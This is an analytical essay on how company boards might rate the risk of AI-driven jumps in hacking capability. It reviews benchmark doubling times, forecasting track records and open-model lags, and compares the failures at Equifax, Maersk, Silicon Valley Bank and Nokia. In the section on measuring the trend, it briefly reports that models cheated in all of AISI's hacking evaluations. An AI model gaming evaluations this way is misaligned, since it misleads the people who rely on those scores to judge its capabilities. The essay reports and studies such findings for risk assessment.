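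This is a good reply, and it limits what eight months without a catastrophe can show. The claim that capability does not quickly become loss has mostly been tested while access to the capability was restricted. The PHP episode is a partial exception, since anyone could study the fix and millions of attempted attacks followed. But those attackers probably did not have Mythos-class models, and the flaws were unusually awkward to exploit.

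People who reject the ordinary-risk view can explain a year with few attacks by restricted access, then by flaws that are hard to exploit, then by a lag in the data. At some point a board can reasonably ask what evidence would change their minds. Defenders of the ordinary-risk view should answer the same question, because their claim that "the defences are the same" would remain true however many companies were hacked.

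### What the next year could settle

| What to watch | Favours ordinary cyber risk | Favours structural change |
|---|---|---|
| The months after a downloadable model matches Mythos Preview | Break-ins stay about level | Break-ins climb, including at companies that patch on schedule |
| AISI's planned test networks with active defences | Models that took over undefended networks mostly fail | They mostly succeed |
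| The next flaw as widespread as PHP2Shell | Millions of attempts, few victims | Criminals have a reliable attack before most companies have patched |
| Insurers' results for 2026 and 2027 | Claims near plan | Claims far above plan, as in 2019 |

Insurance claims are the closest thing to a measure of losses across many companies, but the data arrive late. If insurers see the full effect only in their annual results, as they did after 2019, most of the evidence on 2026 should come in early 2027. A moderately bad year would prove little, because it was already quite possible under CyberCube's models before any adjustment for Mythos. But a rise as large as the one in 2019 would be hard to attribute to bad luck.

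Ransomware counts come sooner but are less reliable. Most rely on the names that gangs publish to pressure victims, which leaves out companies that paid quickly and can include companies the gang never hacked. A doubling that lasted several months would be meaningful, but a single bad month often reflects one gang exploiting one flaw.

The logistics company could get a better answer by pooling its records with similar firms. If 50 firms share their incident reports for a year, the company's present estimate of 0.04 serious intrusions per firm implies about two in total, while its post-jump estimate of 0.16 implies eight. The group would see five or more in about 5% of years if nothing had changed and in about 90% of years after a jump. This calculation assumes that the intrusions are independent, so five that came through the same supplier in one week would be much weaker evidence of a jump.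 The firms would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious intrusion, and to report even those they would prefer not to disclose.

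## How well AI capability jumps have been forecast

The logistics company's 10% chance of a jump is invented, and several of its spending decisions depend on it. A real board that entered such a number in its register would have to explain where the number came from. The board could look at measured trends in what AI models can do, or at how accurate past forecasts of those trends have been.

### How researchers measure the trend

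For hacking, the most useful trend comes from AISI. Its researchers measure the length of each capture-the-flag challenge by the time a human expert would need. They timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then run a model on all the tasks, estimate how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and calculate the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. This length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They fit an exponential curve to the results for the best models at each date to estimate how quickly this length doubles.

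In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

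The estimates are weakest for the most capable models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tasks cannot measure the limit of its ability. The curve is also based on few models, though leaving out any one of them keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which is another reason to treat the scores as rough.

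AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare old models with new ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from around the start of July, reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lifts the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 and makes the trend through the past year's models about 60% steeper. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. Fifty million tokens would cost around $40, based on the $85 or so that AISI reported for 100 million with a leading closed model. Criminals can spend more than the test allows, so the higher limit is probably more realistic for a company worried about attackers.

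Other groups also find that progress has sped up. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, tested models' hacking skills on a different set of tasks. According to Clark, in *Import AI 452*, it found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two most recent closed models it tested, both released before Mythos Preview, were above both trends.

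Epoch AI measured the April jump in months by fitting a straight line to scores on its combined hacking index since early 2025 and estimating when that trend would have reached each new model's score. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score around November 2026, though perhaps as early as July or as late as May 2027.

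Some of the disagreement about whether April brought a jump came from testing different versions of Mythos Preview. An early version scored close to GPT-5.5, while the one Glasswing partners received was much stronger. Scores on several older benchmarks were also nearly at their maximum, so the difference showed up mainly on newer, harder ones.

### Models released since June

AISI published no newer doubling time between July and late October, so nobody has extended its curve to models from the second half of 2026. The evidence on those models is patchier. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's figures for its autumn model, which solved 42.4% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of writing attacks, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards that customers' versions have. It also says that Astra reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework for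 cybersecurity. Without a score on a common index, it is hard to say whether the 12-point gain is a jump or ordinary progress.

The clearest later break from a forecast is in a different skill, solving problems without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that the time horizon for this skill would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Only months later, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra scored close to the maximum on their tasks.

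### How human forecasters did

In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on language-model benchmarks, and the fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

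The four outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in language models drove them all. The superforecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Multiplying their forecasts gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur, but this calculation assumes independence. A company that multiplies the probabilities of several AI-related risks in its register could similarly underestimate the chance that they occur together.

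The participants overestimated progress in some technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI, working with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

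| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters were furthest off on hacking, the skill that matters most here. The median forecaster expected a rise of 27 points, but the actual rise was 47. Based on the reasons a few dozen people gave, Epoch AI thinks many did not extend the existing trend and many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

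Another widely repeated claim is that AI overtook the superforecasters' 2026 predictions within weeks. It goes back to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

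The model landed within the range of the three medians but fell slightly short of the superforecasters' figure. Anthropic had announced it 13 days before the survey opened, so the panel was partly guessing how an existing model would score. The answers implied that progress would slow, since going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in a little over eight months means a doubling time of about seven months. At the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI found in METR's data, the answer would have been about 6 hours.

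One specialist's forecast also looked too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026 a METR researcher forecast a horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In February METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), the researcher called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. Both forecasts may be impossible to score properly, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

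### Forecasts of practical effect

These forecasts all concern test scores, while a risk register covers losses. A biology trial is one of the few controlled tests of a practical effect that people had forecast. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports 77 people's predictions of the result.

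The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and a stocked laboratory to complete three tasks involved in rebuilding a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half could use the internet. The other half also had AI chatbots from the summer of 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group to finish all three. Only 6.6% and 5.2% did, or about five people and four people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

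The superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is nearly the reverse of the ranking in the 2022 tournament, in which subject experts did better than superforecasters on AI.

This is evidence against assuming that a higher score leads directly to more harm, but it applies poorly to hacking. A chatbot can't do lab work, and novices' manual skill was probably part of what limited them, whereas an AI agent can carry out much of a computer intrusion itself. The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the chatbot group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026.

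Other forecasts of real-world effects were wrong, some too low and others too high. Forecasters in Epoch AI's 2025 review expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's main problem, but about 0.6% did. A company's intrusion estimate could likewise be too high or too low, and past forecasts provide no standard correction.

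### Trends and breaks from trend

People can forecast continued progress fairly well, at least a year ahead and on existing tests. Extending the trend was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, and the median forecast for 2025 was close to most results, though not the one on hacking. For risk from steady improvement, a register can use a published doubling time, with the trigger approach's existing allowance for growth between reviews.

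I know of no forecast that predicted a break from trend in April 2026, and some informed people expected a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, argued that the fast recent pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

It is hard to tell a break from a steep trend, though. April looks like a large break if the doubling time is 8 months, but a smaller one if it is 4.7 months. At the higher token limit, some of the apparent break may have been a steep trend that the test's cap had hidden. If the faster pace continues, people will eventually describe April as an early point on a new curve.

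A board can partly avoid this problem by forecasting when an ability will arrive instead of whether there will be a jump. If models had followed Epoch AI's trend line, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level by about November 2026. In January 2026, a claim that attackers would have such tools within two or three years would have been much easier to defend than any estimate of the chance of a jump that year. The jump gave boards about seven months less to prepare.

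### What a board could have defended in January 2026

A board that met in January 2026 could not have used the 4.7-month figure, which AISI estimated in February and published in May. It had access to the 8-month estimate and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, but neither gives the probability of a jump. The report says that models began completing expert-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023.

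To make a starting estimate of the probability of a jump, a board can pick a set of similar past periods, called a reference class, and calculate the share that contained one. Measurements of time horizons go back to 2019, so they cover seven full years through the end of 2025.

The best candidate for a jump in those years is 2024, when reasoning models arrived. One of them, OpenAI's o3, raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, according to Epoch AI's review. The next best is 2023, when GPT-4 was released. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on Epoch AI's general index, and the best non-reasoning model almost a year later scored 126.5, so rivals took about a year to catch up. A looser definition of a jump might add GPT-3 in 2020. No year would qualify if a jump had to visibly increase break-ins at ordinary companies.

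With so few years of data, the raw share is unstable, and a count of zero would imply that a jump is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for small samples by adding one to the number of events and two to the number of years, so one jump in seven years becomes 2 ÷ 9, or 22%.

| What counts as a jump | Years with one, 2019–2025 | Estimate for 2026 | Estimate for 2027, with 2026 included |
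|---|---|---|---|
| Only jumps that visibly raised break-ins | 0 of 7 | 11% | 10% |
| Reasoning models | 1 of 7 | 22% | 30% |
| Reasoning models and GPT-4 | 2 of 7 | 33% | 40% |
| Those two and GPT-3 | 3 of 7 | 44% | 50% |

In the last column, April 2026 counts as a jump in every row except the first, which excludes it because there is little public record of harm since then.

Forecasts made at the time fall at the lower end of this range. In mid-December 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, gave about a 15% chance that a model released by the end of August 2026 would have a METR horizon of 16 hours or more (Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*). That would have required the horizon to double about every 4.5 months. The METR researcher's January range implied a 20% chance of a horizon above 40 hours by December, when the horizon would be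 a little under 20 hours on trend. A horizon above 40 hours would be at least one doubling above trend, or a bit more than six months ahead, which is close to what Epoch AI later measured for Mythos Preview on hacking.

By early February, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* put the probability of a time horizon above 16 hours at 71%. Its deadline was four months later than the December forecast's, which explains part of the difference, but a board that had copied December's figure into its register would already have needed to revisit it.

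I think a board in January 2026 could have defended any estimate from about 15% to 35% for a clear jump in AI capability during the year, but would have struggled to defend 1%. If the true chance were 1% a year, the probability of two or more jumps in seven years would be about 1 in 500. The defensible range falls in the top two likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register, so "rare" would have been the wrong label.

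The logistics company's 10% estimate can still be defended because it covers only jumps that quadruple the company's intrusions, and only the strictest count, at 11%, is limited to such jumps. If the board replaced 10% with 30% but kept the post-jump figure of 0.16 intrusions, it would combine the frequency of all jumps with the damage of the worst kind. That error would lead it to buy the sealed network zones, which pay for themselves above a 17% probability once the directors count the company's possible failure. Recording a 30% chance of a jump and a one-in-three chance that a jump quadruples intrusions would give the same 10% and show both judgments.

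Even the strict figure is uncertain, because the count alone can't rule out a much higher or lower rate. A true rate of 35% a year would still produce seven quiet years in a row about 5% of the time, and at 1% a year seven quiet years would be normal. The reference class also treats 2019 as comparable to 2026, although AI companies now spend far more.

### The time before anyone can download it

Forecasts of how quickly an AI ability spreads have been somewhat better than forecasts of when it first appears, though Anthropic's first estimate was too long. In April it expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with hacking ability similar to Mythos'. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came close within a month. Both companies restricted access, so the time until a comparable open-weight model appears matters more to an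 ordinary firm.

In July, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the hacking ability of a closed model from February. Lyptus Research had measured a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its hacking index. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months across all abilities since January 2026, so open models seem to trail by more in hacking than in general.

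Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* finds that they are four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

The lag also depends on whether a board cares about a first success or a reliable one. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6 had got in February, while the best US models averaged 28.5. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 attack-writing tasks, while the leading models did so in an average of 20. The lag was therefore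 little more than three months for a first success, but in reliability Kimi K3 was about five months behind Claude Opus 4.6 and still well short of Mythos Preview.

Open models may take longer to match a jump than to match ordinary progress. If they keep trailing the old trend by four to seven months, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend in April 2026, they would match it 11 to 14 months later, between March and June 2027. A lag of four to seven months behind the frontier itself would put the match between August and November 2026. The dates are approximate because the calculation mixes different tests.

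Some abilities have already spread. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For a board deciding which projects to start on the day of the next announcement, three months is the cautious planning figure. A nine-month project, such as the sealed network zones, would finish in time only if the longer estimates are right.

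## What boards got wrong about earlier fast-moving technology risks

A board can have a defensible forecast and still misjudge a risk, because the rating also depends on facts about the company that are usually known to staff several levels below the directors. Four failures are documented well enough for outsiders to trace what happened to those facts. Equifax, an American credit bureau, lost the personal data of about 148 million people in 2017. In the same year, the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the Danish shipping group Maersk. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw most of its deposits within two days. Nokia was selling half the world's smartphones at the end of 2007 and agreed to sell its phone business less than six years later.

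The last row of the table shows what mainly went wrong. "Likelihood" means managers rated the risk too low, "scenario" means they prepared for a different event, "timing" means they relied on an outdated rating, and "knowledge" means people in the company knew something the directors did not.

| | Equifax | Maersk | Silicon Valley Bank | Nokia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the risk written down? | Yes, by internal auditors in 2015 | Partly, in a 2016 plan to improve security | Yes, with a numerical limit | Competition was; the weakness of Nokia's own software mostly was not |
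| How did the company rate it? | The missing fix was "critical" | Not public | Over the limit, until managers changed the assumptions | Managers thought Nokia's software could compete |
| When did anyone last review it? | 2015 and 2016, with problems still open in 2017 | 2016 | Repeatedly in 2022 | Throughout, using optimistic reports |
| Who could have challenged the rating? | Technology committee, internal audit | Board, senior IT managers | Risk committee, supervisors; the chief risk officer's post was empty for months | Middle managers, directors |
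| What reached the board? | Thin records; news of the breach took over three weeks | Not public | No clear warning about liquidity until November 2022 | Mostly good news |
| Main failure | Knowledge | Scenario | Likelihood, then scenario | Knowledge |

None of the four organizations has published its risk register, so the evidence comes from investigators, researchers and insiders. Outdated information harmed Equifax and the bank, but more frequent reviews alone would probably not have prevented the harm at either, because the reviewers would still have been looking at the wrong figures.

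### Equifax and a fix rated critical

On 6 March 2017 the Apache Foundation released a fix for a severe flaw in its Struts software, which Equifax used to run the website where consumers dispute items in their credit reports. *Data Breach at Equifax* (Srinivasan, Pitcher and Goldberg, 2017) uses congressional reports and press coverage to reconstruct what happened next. Company policy gave staff 48 hours from release to install a critical fix, but the security team did not email its warning to about 430 employees until 9 March, after the deadline. Attackers found the unpatched server on 10 March. They began collecting personal data on 13 May and continued for eleven weeks.

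Equifax didn't fix the server because nobody in charge knew it needed fixing. The company had no complete list of its hardware and software, and neither the security staff nor the executive responsible for the dispute website knew that the site ran Struts. Two teams scanned for the flaw and found nothing, and Equifax generally treated a clean scan as proof of repair. The monthly slides on security threats listed the fix in March but not in April, because the team usually dropped old flaws. A risk register can also lose items because they are old, even though nobody has dealt with them.

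There had been many warnings about the wider problem. Equifax's internal auditors reported in 2015 that 8,500 vulnerabilities had not been fixed and that patching ran on "the honor system". In August 2017 Equifax found six flaws in the dispute system, three of which the auditors had raised in 2015. In April 2017 Cyence, a firm that estimates financial losses from cyber incidents, estimated that Equifax had a 50% chance of a breach within a year and ranked its security second to last among 23 financial firms. BitSight, a security rating firm, gave it an F for application security and a D for patching.

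Equifax's board had expertise in technology, but this did not prevent the company's data breach. Equifax was the only one of the three big American credit bureaus whose board had a separate technology committee, and a former chief technology officer of several large companies chaired the committee. News of the breach was also slow to reach the board. The chief security officer did not normally attend the chief executive's quarterly leadership meetings and reported to the chief legal officer, who had no background in IT. The lead director first heard of the breach 24 days after staff spotted it, and the full board two or three days later.

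Richard Smith, Equifax's chief executive until that September, told the U.S. House of Representatives that the company saw millions of suspicious events a year, so the activity in late July had not seemed unusual. He blamed an employee who had not passed on the warning and a scanner that had missed the flaw. Graeme Payne, an executive who believed he was the employee Smith meant, answered that a company has a problem if it depends on a senior vice president forwarding such emails.

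The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) summarises a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff, who called the breach "entirely preventable". They reviewed more than 122,000 pages, but the three former employees who gave transcribed interviews had all worked directly with IT, so the evidence is much weaker on what directors knew than on patching.

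The Multi-State Regulatory Agencies' *Consent Order* of June 2018, which eight state regulators agreed with Equifax, gives the best indication of what the board lacked. It gave the board 90 days to review and approve a written risk assessment, in effect a risk register, covering the threats to personal data, the likelihood of each, the possible damage and the controls in place. It also required that the audit committee receive a list of every open issue, with its age, at least quarterly, and that the minutes record in more detail which management reports directors had seen. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the regulators' criticisms. It later told shareholders that it had changed the membership of its audit and technology committees and involved directors in security training and crisis planning.

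The Equifax breach complicates the case for treating an AI capability jump as ordinary cyber risk. The standard defences would have worked, as that approach predicts, and company policy required them, but directors had no reliable way to tell that they were missing. A board that takes this approach needs evidence that its controls are working, such as the age of the oldest uninstalled critical fix and an independent check on a sample of scans that found no problems.

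### Maersk and a weapon aimed at Ukraine

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a Windows hacking tool that researchers attribute to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier. The WannaCry ransomware used the tool 28 days after the leak, and NotPetya used it 46 days later. For most companies this was a small capability jump, because something only an intelligence agency had been able to do became possible for anyone overnight.

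NotPetya's makers, whom Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid the malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*, it entered through a computer at Maersk's Odessa office and spread across the whole network. It stole passwords from infected machines, so it could reach computers that had the Microsoft fix. Maersk was not the target and did not have to make any unusual mistake to be hit.

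Knake, of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Maersk put the lost revenue and clean-up costs at $200–300 million. Accounts of the recovery differ. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* describes more than 60,000 infected PCs and a rebuild that took five weeks with help from over 130 Deloitte staff. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. Both were describing their own organisation's work, and they may have been counting different stages of the recovery.

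Snabe also said that Maersk had been only average at cybersecurity. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired, which relies largely on unnamed employees, IT staff proposed redesigning the company's security in 2016. Senior managers approved and funded the redesign, but it did not count towards the bonuses of the most senior IT managers, and they never carried it out. If this account is right, a risk register could have accurately listed an owner, a plan and a budget for a control that did not exist.

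Greenberg's account also suggests that Maersk had prepared to lose a few servers, but not nearly all of them at once. Its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that hold a network's map of users and permissions, copied their data to one another. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected, and the whole recovery depended on that server's copy. A risk manager who assumed the servers would fail independently would have put the chance of losing them all close to zero.

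Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief after the attack, concluded that companies cannot stop every attack and have to build the ability to respond. Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* quotes his view that even a global company cannot defeat state-funded weapons. That is a reasonable reading of the 2017 attack, although it is also a convenient one for a company that had not carried out its own security plan.

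### Silicon Valley Bank and the changed assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. As rates rose in 2022, the market value of those bonds fell. Most of the customers were technology companies and their investors, and 94% of deposits were above the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

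The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks, and that the Federal Reserve's own supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become. The bank had documented the risk. It calculated how far its economic value would fall if interest rates rose by a set amount, and compared the result with a limit that it had exceeded on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which improved the measure even though the bank had sold nothing.

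A single assumption can determine whether a bank meets its risk limit. A hypothetical bank owns $100 billion of bonds that lose about 5% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise, so a two-point rise costs it $10 billion. It also holds $100 billion of deposits that pay little interest, and these become more valuable to the bank as rates rise, provided that customers stay. If customers stay for two years, the gain is about 100 × 2 × 2%, or $4 billion, and the net loss is $6 billion. If they stay for three years, the gain is $6 billion and the net loss is $4 billion. Assuming three years instead of two therefore brings the bank within a $5 billion loss limit.

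The bank also failed its own tests of whether it could survive a rush of withdrawals, and managers again responded partly by making the assumptions easier. The limit should have worked as a trigger, but managers kept the threshold and changed how they measured against it. The logistics company's rule that only the full board may change a trigger would therefore also need to cover how the company measures whether the trigger has been reached.

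The directors were poorly placed to object. According to the Federal Reserve's review, management's updates to them did not properly highlight the bank's liquidity problems until November 2022, four months before it failed. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year. Its supervisors could have demanded improvements but were slow to do so.

On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about 24% of its deposits at the end of 2022. They asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, and regulators closed the bank. In 2008, Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail, lost about $17 billion over roughly ten days. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, thought that social media, closely connected customers and instant transfers might have permanently changed the speed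 of bank runs. The evidence on this point is less complete because the review covered events only up to 8 March, the day before the run.

A plan to sell assets or raise money over several weeks was defensible by the standards of 2008, but it was useless against a bank run that took two days. Incident plans written for slow attackers have the same weakness against frontier models.

### Nokia and missing bad news

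When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, Nokia had the money, engineers and customers to compete. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) interviewed managers, engineers and outside experts to find out why Nokia failed to produce a matching phone by 2010. They trace much of the failure to fear. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and pressed middle managers for results without telling them how serious the threat was. Middle managers feared their bosses and colleagues, and kept bad news about the software to themselves. As a result, top managers were too optimistic about what Nokia's engineers could deliver and neglected the long-term software work the company needed.

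Developers inside and outside Nokia knew that Symbian, its main smartphone software, was hard to work with. Its intended successor was several product generations away. People in the company had the information that would have changed the risk rating, but no one wanted to report it. In a risk register, the owner of a risk is often the manager who looks bad if its rating goes up.

Risto Siilasmaa joined Nokia's board in 2008 and became its chairman in 2012. His memoir, *Transforming Nokia* (2018), describes a board that spent far too little time on the new competitors and their software, and he concluded that no news is bad news. His account fits what Vuori and Huy heard from managers. But he wrote it after leading the company's recovery, which gave him a reason to contrast the old board with the new one. Vuori and Huy's interviewees also knew the outcome, and fear was a more comfortable explanation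 for them than having been wrong.

At the end of 2007, Nokia had half of the smartphone market and Apple had 5%. A board that scored the risk from the iPhone by sales already lost would have rated it low, and would have kept that rating while Nokia's software fell further behind Apple's. Companies that re-rate the risk of AI-assisted hacking only when their own incidents increase are relying on the same kind of late indicator.

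Nokia's later history offers a partial comparison within one company. In *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, Vuori and Huy (2022) studied its move from mobile phones to network equipment between 2007 and 2013, and credit a process in which several groups helped top managers deal with their emotions. This supports the idea that bad news can travel better without a change of industry or country. By then, however, Nokia had a new chief executive and a new chairman, and no one could deny that the phones were failing.

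### Preparing for the year 2000

Boards did act on one technology risk, the year 2000 bug, before it caused harm. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so computers might have read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculated interest, ages and expiry dates. In 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies how to disclose their preparations. The Commerce Department estimated that the US spent about $100 billion on the problem. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, but some failures were serious. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

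One reading of Y2K is that the spending averted disaster. A US Senate committee took this view in February 2000 and put "Crisis Averted" in the title of its final report. The economist John Quiggin has argued instead that governments and consultants exaggerated the danger. The best evidence for his view is that countries that spent much less, including Italy, Russia and South Korea, did not suffer much more. Defenders of the spending reply that some of those countries relied less on old software, and that all of them received corrected products from the same international suppliers.

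Both readings are probably partly right. Banks and telephone companies had found real errors in testing, so repairing their core systems was clearly worthwhile. It is much less clear that every office needed to test or replace everything before the date instead of fixing small faults as they appeared. The Senate committee could point to the absence of harm, but a false alarm would have produced the same result.

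The year 2000 problem was much easier to put in a register than an AI capability jump. Everyone knew the date, the cause was a specific fault that programmers could look for, and a company could count how many of its systems it had checked. Directors never had to settle on a probability, since each program either handled the date correctly or did not. The work also left companies with a list of their systems, which Equifax lacked in 2017. A board that does not know how much to spend on the next jump can safely spend money on such a list.

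### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Investigators study companies that failed, so their cases make the warnings look more predictive than they were. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have ignored a bad security audit, and each of them has a 10% chance of a serious breach in the coming year, compared with 4% for each of the others. On average, 30 of the companies that ignored an audit would suffer a breach, and so would 28 of the others. Someone who examined only those 58 would find an ignored audit at more than half of them, although 270 of the 300 companies that ignored one would have had no serious breach.

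Cyence's 50% estimate looks prophetic for the same reason. One breach isn't enough to tell whether 50% was right, since a breach would also happen fairly often if the chance were 20%. Cyence also rated one company in the group below Equifax, and a fair test of its ratings would have to include what happened to that company and the others.

People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each possible result had been. Readers who had not learned the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%. Readers he had told that the British won put it at about 57%, although he had asked them to judge from the background alone.

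Emails and audit reports also look more important in hindsight. The Struts warning stood out after the breach, but in March 2017 it was one of many emails at a company that saw millions of suspicious events a year. Equifax was still at fault for not enforcing its 48-hour rule and for leaving the auditors' findings open for two years, because it had set the rule and commissioned the audit itself. A good way to judge a past board is by the standards it had already written down.

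The four cases are also a small and mixed group. Only Equifax and Maersk involved hacking, and there is almost no public record of what Maersk's directors discussed. Two of the four cases were judged failures of knowledge, which suggests that honest reporting may matter more than the choice between a risk matrix and a loss model. But researchers who interview managers and investigators who read emails are more likely to find failures of communication than errors in a probability estimate.

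### How courts judge directors afterwards

Judges face the same hindsight problem, so the law makes directors very hard to sue. The leading American rules come from Delaware, where about two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated. Shareholders who think directors failed to oversee a risk can sue on the company's behalf for the damage.

The duty takes its name from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. He also called a claim for failing to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders must show either that directors completely failed to set up a reporting system, or that they set one up and then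 consciously ignored it. Both require bad faith. Carelessness is not enough, and most companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim of failed oversight to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report to it on the subject. Minutes from the years before the outbreak showed no regular discussion of food safety, which the court treated as "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case settled for $60 million, so no court ruled on whether the directors were liable.

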